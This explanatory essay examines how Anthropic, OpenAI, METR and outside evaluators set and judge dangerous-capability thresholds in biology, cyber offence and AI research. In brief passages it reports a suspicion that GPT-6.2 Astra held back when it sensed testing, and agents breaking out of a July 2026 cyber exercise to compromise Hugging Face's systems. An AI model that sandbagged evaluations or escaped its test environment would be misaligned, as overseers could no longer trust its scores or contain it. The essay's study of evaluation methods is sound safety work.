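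A score near zero didn't mean that the models were poor at protein work in general. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and pick candidates, and designing a binder is a different task from identifying one among near-identical alternatives. Still, anyone who had judged the GPT-6 family by Astra's 0% would probably not have expected this result.

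### Anthropic's judgements on CB-2

Anthropic also runs automated tests for its expert-level threshold. Its card for Claude Opus 5 lists two, one on predicting AAV packaging and one on working out how RNA sequences behave and designing new ones. But Anthropic's decisions about CB-2 have depended mostly on specialists who work with the model or grade what others produce with it.

In 2026, Anthropic judged that three Mythos models in a row fell short of CB-2. It called the June decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It held its judgment of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and kept the biology safeguards on the public version unchanged.

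The next decision came in November, with Mythos 5.2. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios with the model's help. One scenario was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other was about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model.

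Sixteen hours is two working days, so by the graders' estimate the model made the work more than seven times as fast. The participants' own view is weaker evidence of a large speedup than it seems, because a team that could have done the job unaided in three days would also say, correctly, that it couldn't have done it in two.

However, no report on any model so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and running analyses, but that it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. CB-2 concerns the judgement of a rare specialist, and on this evidence the model lacks it. The exercise supports Anthropic's decision, though it also shows a large gain in speed within a single generation of models.

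thezvi agrees with the decision but complains that nobody knows what result would have changed it. If graders had estimated 30 working days, or if one report had scored 5 for feasibility, would Anthropic have declared that the model had reached CB-2? The blogger calls these marginal assessments "a function of vibes" and doubts that the method would catch a decisive improvement in advance. Anthropic's policy concedes much of the point, since it declines to specify beforehand which evaluations will settle the matter.

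This is partly deliberate. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, changed both how Anthropic words its thresholds and how it uses them. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy puts less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and if a new model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, the company must discuss how it affects the last report.

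An overall assessment can use evidence that a pass-or-fail rule would ignore. A strict rule treats a model one point below the bar on every test the same as one that scored zero, and Anthropic had already struggled with results for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that fell between its rule-out and rule-in bars. But an assessment with no fixed numbers is much harder for outsiders to check, and "significantly more capable" is itself a threshold without a number. Also, if Anthropic reports each model as a change from the last, it may dismiss each small change and keep an old conclusion after the reasons for it no longer hold. thezvi raises this risk about the company's argument that its models are unlikely to act against their developers' wishes, but the same could happen with biology.

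The evidence behind the CB-2 decisions also has gaps. Anthropic relied on very few people for Mythos 5.1, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. Three experts with similar training could easily all miss the same danger.

On the RNA task, Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. It gave the model a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). At the public model's price, a million tokens cost about $50, while three hours of a specialist's time, at $150 to $250 an hour, cost $450 to $750. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, so the comparison may understate what this one can do. Anthropic could check by plotting the model's score against tokens used. If the score is still rising at a million tokens, it understates the model's ability and can't be used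 to rule anything out.

The CB-2 threshold is also biased toward finding that a model falls short, so even a completely honest assessor will tend to reach that conclusion until quite late. One missing ability is enough to support it, whereas concluding that the model has reached CB-2 requires evidence about nearly the whole path to a novel weapon, which Anthropic can't safely test.

### Warning levels below the threshold

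One proposed remedy is to keep thresholds like CB-1 and CB-2 and add warning levels between them. The developer would tie each level to something it can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often a specialist has to correct it. The developer would also commit in advance to a response for each level. Strong partial evidence would then lead to some extra protection by default, and the developer would have to justify doing nothing.

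For example, before testing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic might have promised to widen its biology filters if graders estimated that the work would take more than ten working days unaided. Opus 5.5 would have fallen below that threshold and Mythos 5.2 above it. Anthropic can adjust its filters by degrees, as it did when it loosened them in November. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considered the safeguards just as robust.

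Somebody has to choose the threshold, and nobody can justify a particular number. Using several warning levels means choosing several such numbers. Noisy results also make any level hard to apply. In Anthropic's trials with PhD biologists, the average number of critical failures went from 5.6 to 6.6 and then to 4.3 over three models. If Anthropic had set a warning level at six failures or fewer, it would have tightened safeguards for the first model, had grounds to relax them for the second, and tightened them again for the third. The groups had only 10 to 12 people, so much of that movement could have been due to chance.

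More levels also produce more false alarms. With six independent measures, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 47%. After a few false alarms, staff may start to treat warnings as routine.

Still, a developer can tolerate a rough warning level because the response to it is small and easy to reverse. If ten days is too cautious, some biologists lose access to a few more answers for a while. Misplacing the final threshold, CB-2, does more damage, because Anthropic would then either sell a dangerous model or severely restrict a harmless one.

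### Starting from a tolerable risk

Stelling and Murray's group proposes that developers first state how much risk they will accept and then work back to a threshold score. This would give a reason for the threshold, and the public could debate the accepted risk without knowing any virology.

Righetti's estimates allow a rough attempt at setting a threshold. In his scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus from 1% to 11%, and the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. As an invented example, a government might accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points, or one extra epidemic every thousand years. If the risk rises linearly with the share of graduates able to make a virus, it would reach that limit when the share is about 2.2%, or 12% of the way from 1% to 11%.

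A developer would then have to find out whether its model raises graduates' success rate from 1% to 2.2%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 1,700 people in each group. At the 2025 laboratory trial's cost per person, it would cost more than $40 million, and several new models would come out before it finished.

The estimates are also too uncertain to settle on 2.2%. At the top of Righetti's 90% range, where the annual risk rises to 13%, an increase in graduates' success rate from 1% to just about 1.1% is enough to reach the limit. At the bottom, AI adds no risk, so there is no limit.

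Even so, the calculation is useful because it shows that for a threat involving millions of graduates, a gain far too small for any affordable trial to detect could matter. A developer that waits for a statistically significant result in a trial of ordinary size is accepting a much larger risk than the one in this example, even if it doesn't say so. Working backwards from risk is more useful for revealing such choices than for producing a test score.

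### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* noted in 2025 that Anthropic would face no external penalty for breaking its policy beyond possible damage to its reputation. An outside evaluator has less to lose from an unfavorable result and may notice things that the developer's staff miss.

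SecureBio caught the lapse in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals before release, but it had little time. It got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and received updated versions on 6 November. It finished its report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Three weeks is enough time for an evaluator to run benchmarks and question a model at length, but not to run a laboratory trial. An evaluator that finds a problem on the last day can't do much about it unless the company is willing to delay.

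Anthropic has given outsiders less of a role in biology. It let outside groups examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. Three outside groups tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR. METR's findings concerned AI research. Where testing would be too slow or too sensitive, a company could instead let an outsider read its unpublished results, ask follow-up questions and say publicly whether the conclusion holds up.

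Independent evaluators can still disagree about where the threshold should be. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology, but below Critical. According to thezvi, the model improved slightly overall on OpenAI's expert-level tests, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Sequitur Research, which simulated laboratory work, found large improvements. OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether the model would come up with new threats. Turner quotes their verdict that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways.

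These findings can all be true, because knowing facts, running a laboratory and having original ideas are different skills. But OpenAI has no agreed way of combining the findings into one judgment. If original ideas are the bottleneck for an expert-level threat, the two scientists' verdict matters most and the model is well short of Critical. If skilled laboratory labour is the bottleneck, Sequitur's result matters most, and OpenAI has not set an indicative threshold for that exercise. Meanwhile, OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology, starting with four scenarios to analyse in detail.

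thezvi offers a less comfortable explanation for the flat scores, which is that GPT-6.2 Astra sensed it was being tested and held back. This is a suspicion based on the overall pattern, and no one has shown that it happened on the biology tests. The model did show more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, though, and Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. If a model does worse whenever it suspects a test, an outside evaluator who gives it the same kind of test will get the same misleadingly low score.

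## How thresholds are judged in cybersecurity and AI research

In biology, OpenAI had to ask 14 experts which scores would worry them, because nobody can safely test a model on the real task. In cybersecurity, a developer can give the model a copy of real software in an isolated environment and see whether it breaks in. Experts still build the test and check the result, but how well they would have done themselves matters much less. AI research falls in between. Developers can watch models do real research, and they use human completion times mainly to measure how much skilled labour a task represents.

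### What OpenAI counts as Critical

An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw in software, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
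- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

A hardened system has extra protections that make a flaw difficult to exploit. Neither condition includes an expert's score. Jackson and colleagues compared the industry's cyber thresholds in January 2026 and found that some other developers do define their thresholds by comparison with people.

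| Developer | One of its conditions | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person could find and exploit valuable new flaws | Undergraduate-level understanding of cyberattacks |
| Magic | An expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws falls at least tenfold | The expert's cost without the model |
| Meta | The model finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software | Flaws that would take expert teams a month or more |

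Jackson's group objects that many of these thresholds rely only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. Cybersecurity does have such evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Evaluators can compare a model's test results with cases like this one, but biology has no comparable record.

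### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model solved nearly all of the ordinary exercises. It completed 14 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, up from 11 for GPT-5.4. To decide whether the model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI ran it for days at a time against widely used, hardened software, including browsers. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws and analysed their causes, but it produced no working exploit of critical severity against any of the projects in its standard configuration. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work, and classified it as High.

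This rule-out is stronger than those in biology because OpenAI tested something close to the dangerous ability instead of a proxy. It still depends on elicitation. In separate tests of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found that performance kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a model that fails within a few days might succeed with a larger budget.

A success is much easier to interpret than a failure. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused whatever internal work with Astra did not meet its new security requirements. Twenty-five days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

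The most direct evidence came from tests on a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's own experts supervised only for safety and to validate the results, and were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for the browser. The experts then found that the copy it had tested lacked some of the public version's protections, so they had Astra try again on the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

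OpenAI did not need to know whether an average security researcher could have done the same in 41 hours, and the comparison would be awkward because Astra could use up to 64 agents at once. But without the experts, OpenAI might have counted the first browser result as a success against fully protected software.

Benchmark scores were less useful. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then remembered and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The gap between the models looks far larger on the new set, though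 the two sets may not use the same scoring. The old test was saturated, and memorised answers had probably raised its scores.

### How many systems are "many"?

It is debatable whether these results meet OpenAI's definition. The first condition requires exploits in *many* hardened systems, but the expert-led results that OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

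I think OpenAI was right to declare the threshold reached. A model that can break into two very different hardened systems, each in under two days, can probably break into others, and waiting for more examples would mainly have delayed the safeguards. But someone who reads "many" strictly, or who counts only systems that Irregular calls fully hardened, could reasonably disagree. Direct testing has replaced the question of which score is dangerous with narrower questions about how many targets a model must defeat and how well protected they must be, which are easier to argue about because both sides can look at the same result.

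The makers of the software can also check some of the evidence. OpenAI reported the flaws to them, so they can confirm and fix each one. The public can't check this evidence yet because OpenAI is withholding the products' names while some systems remain unpatched.

The decision had immediate effects. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The version it released more widely on 3 September refuses to write even demonstration exploits.

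### Thirty-two steps and twenty hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that even expert-level hacking challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack on an organisation strings together dozens of steps across several machines. It therefore built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours.

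GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 had not managed. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Ten attempts are therefore too few to show how much the model had improved, although one success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack.

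Errors compound over 32 steps, as they do in a biology project. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a success rate of about 93% per step would mean finishing 10% of attempts, and about 98% would mean finishing 60%. A test of single steps could easily miss the difference between 93% and 98%.

The estimate of how long human experts need does not affect whether the model succeeded. GPT-5.5 completed the attack once, whether experts would take 10 hours or 40. The estimate only helps readers judge how much skilled work the model did, so an error in it matters less than an error in an expert baseline used as a threshold.

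The bigger uncertainty is how closely the simulation resembles a real network. AISI left out many features of real networks, including defensive tools, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended organisations on its own. The lack of defenders in the simulation matters because real defenders limit how often an attacker can try. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, but a real organisation might notice the first few failures and lock the attacker out.

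### Measuring AI research in human hours

Developers also set thresholds for models that can do AI research, because such models could speed up the development of more capable ones, perhaps so much that safeguards can't keep up. OpenAI again uses a human comparison here, defining High as the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer.

One of OpenAI's tests uses 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% and Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI still considers below its indicative threshold for High. OpenAI's researchers eventually fixed all the bugs, so their collective score is 100% by construction. A single mid-career engineer facing all 41 would presumably score lower, perhaps lower than Astra. OpenAI could find out by giving the bugs to engineers who had not worked on those experiments.

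A test based on real-world tasks can still give misleading reassurance. One such test consisted of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. In April, the best of the three models OpenAI compared solved only 5.8%. OpenAI later stopped using the test after finding that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions.

METR measures how long a task a model can complete, using skilled people's time as the scale. In the paper that introduced this measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, called it the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps:

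1. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours, it counts as a four-hour task.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

For example, a model that succeeds at 90% of ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks has a time horizon of two hours. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them much sooner.

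The people METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They start each task unfamiliar with the project, as a new hire would, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone who knew it. But METR averages only the successful times, which biases the figures downward. If two more people had given up on a four-hour task after ten hours each, it would still count as a four-hour task.

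### Five measured times out of thirty-one

METR has no measured human times for most of its longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 in January, it increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26. These long tasks matter most for the newest models, which complete nearly all the shorter ones.

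If the estimates for the long tasks were twice the true times, a model with a reported horizon of 16 hours would really have a horizon of about eight. METR found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, so the error would amount to about three months of progress. It would also make the trend look too steep, because it would affect recent models more than older ones.

Measuring the missing times would be laborious but possible. Three successful attempts at each of the 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours, or about 16 weeks of full-time work for one person, plus any time spent on failed attempts. But longer tasks would take more work to time, and METR already warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To measure a model with a horizon of a month, it would have to pay people to spend a month on a single task.

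The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. With the larger set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's best estimate was 320 minutes, with a plausible range of about three to twelve hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points out that METR's 2025 data contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for that year's models. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

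A METR result such as "this model completes half of the tasks that take a professional five hours" is easier to understand than a score of 48% on a troubleshooting exam. But developers can't use it to decide when to add safeguards, because nobody knows how long the tasks a model can complete must be before it can take over AI research. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which research usually lacks, and models do worse on messier work.

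### Thresholds defined by effect

Anthropic avoids some of these problems by defining its AI-research threshold by an outcome, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. The company doesn't need to decide what an average researcher can do or which exam represents research. A model that causes such a doubling crosses the threshold, whether it does so by writing code, choosing better experiments or doing something nobody thought to test.

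This can produce a very different result from a test of individual skills. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project and running experiments takes the other 60%. A model that made coding instantaneous would do very well on a programming benchmark but would increase the pace of research by only two-thirds (1 / 0.6 = 1.67). A model that halved the number of rounds of coding and experiments would double the pace, even if it wrote no code and scored far worse on the benchmark.

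But an effect is hard to attribute to a model. If a company's research speeds up after it has hired more people and bought more chips, the company has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without the model. An effect also appears late. If Anthropic needed six months of data to call a doubling sustained, it would by then have made progress that would have taken a year at the old pace, and the model responsible would have been in use throughout. A developer therefore still needs earlier signs, such as rising time horizons, even though they are less directly connected to the outcome it cares about.

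### What biology could borrow

Evaluators in biology could use more tests in which a model has to finish a piece of work. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, for example, a model tries to rebuild biological AI systems from published papers. The helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The original result is the standard, so evaluators don't need to know what an average expert would score. For laboratory work, researchers could link harmless tasks into one long project, as AISI did with its network, instead of having people do each task separately, as in the 2025 trial.

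Before another trial with novices, researchers could also time a few trained technicians on the same tasks. They could then report that novices with a model took, say, three times as long as a technician, or never finished. Anthropic's graders only estimated how long the Mythos 5.2 teams' work would take without the model, and Anthropic could check that estimate by having a few teams do the work without it.

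In biology, evaluators can't take the last step, demonstrating the dangerous ability itself. The biological equivalent of Astra's 41 hours with the browser would be making a dangerous pathogen, which would create the threat the test was meant to detect. A software maker can patch a known flaw, but nobody can patch an escaped pathogen or a leaked design. Cyber tests can also cause harm. During one in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of the exercise and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

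Biology evaluations often leave doubts that a demonstration would settle. On a SecureBio test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, Astra's helpful-only version gave the first answer to earn full marks on both criteria. Expert reviewers saw possible problems with the answer's efficiency and reliability and could not tell whether it would work in practice. In cybersecurity, reviewers with similar doubts would next run the model's solution to see whether it worked.
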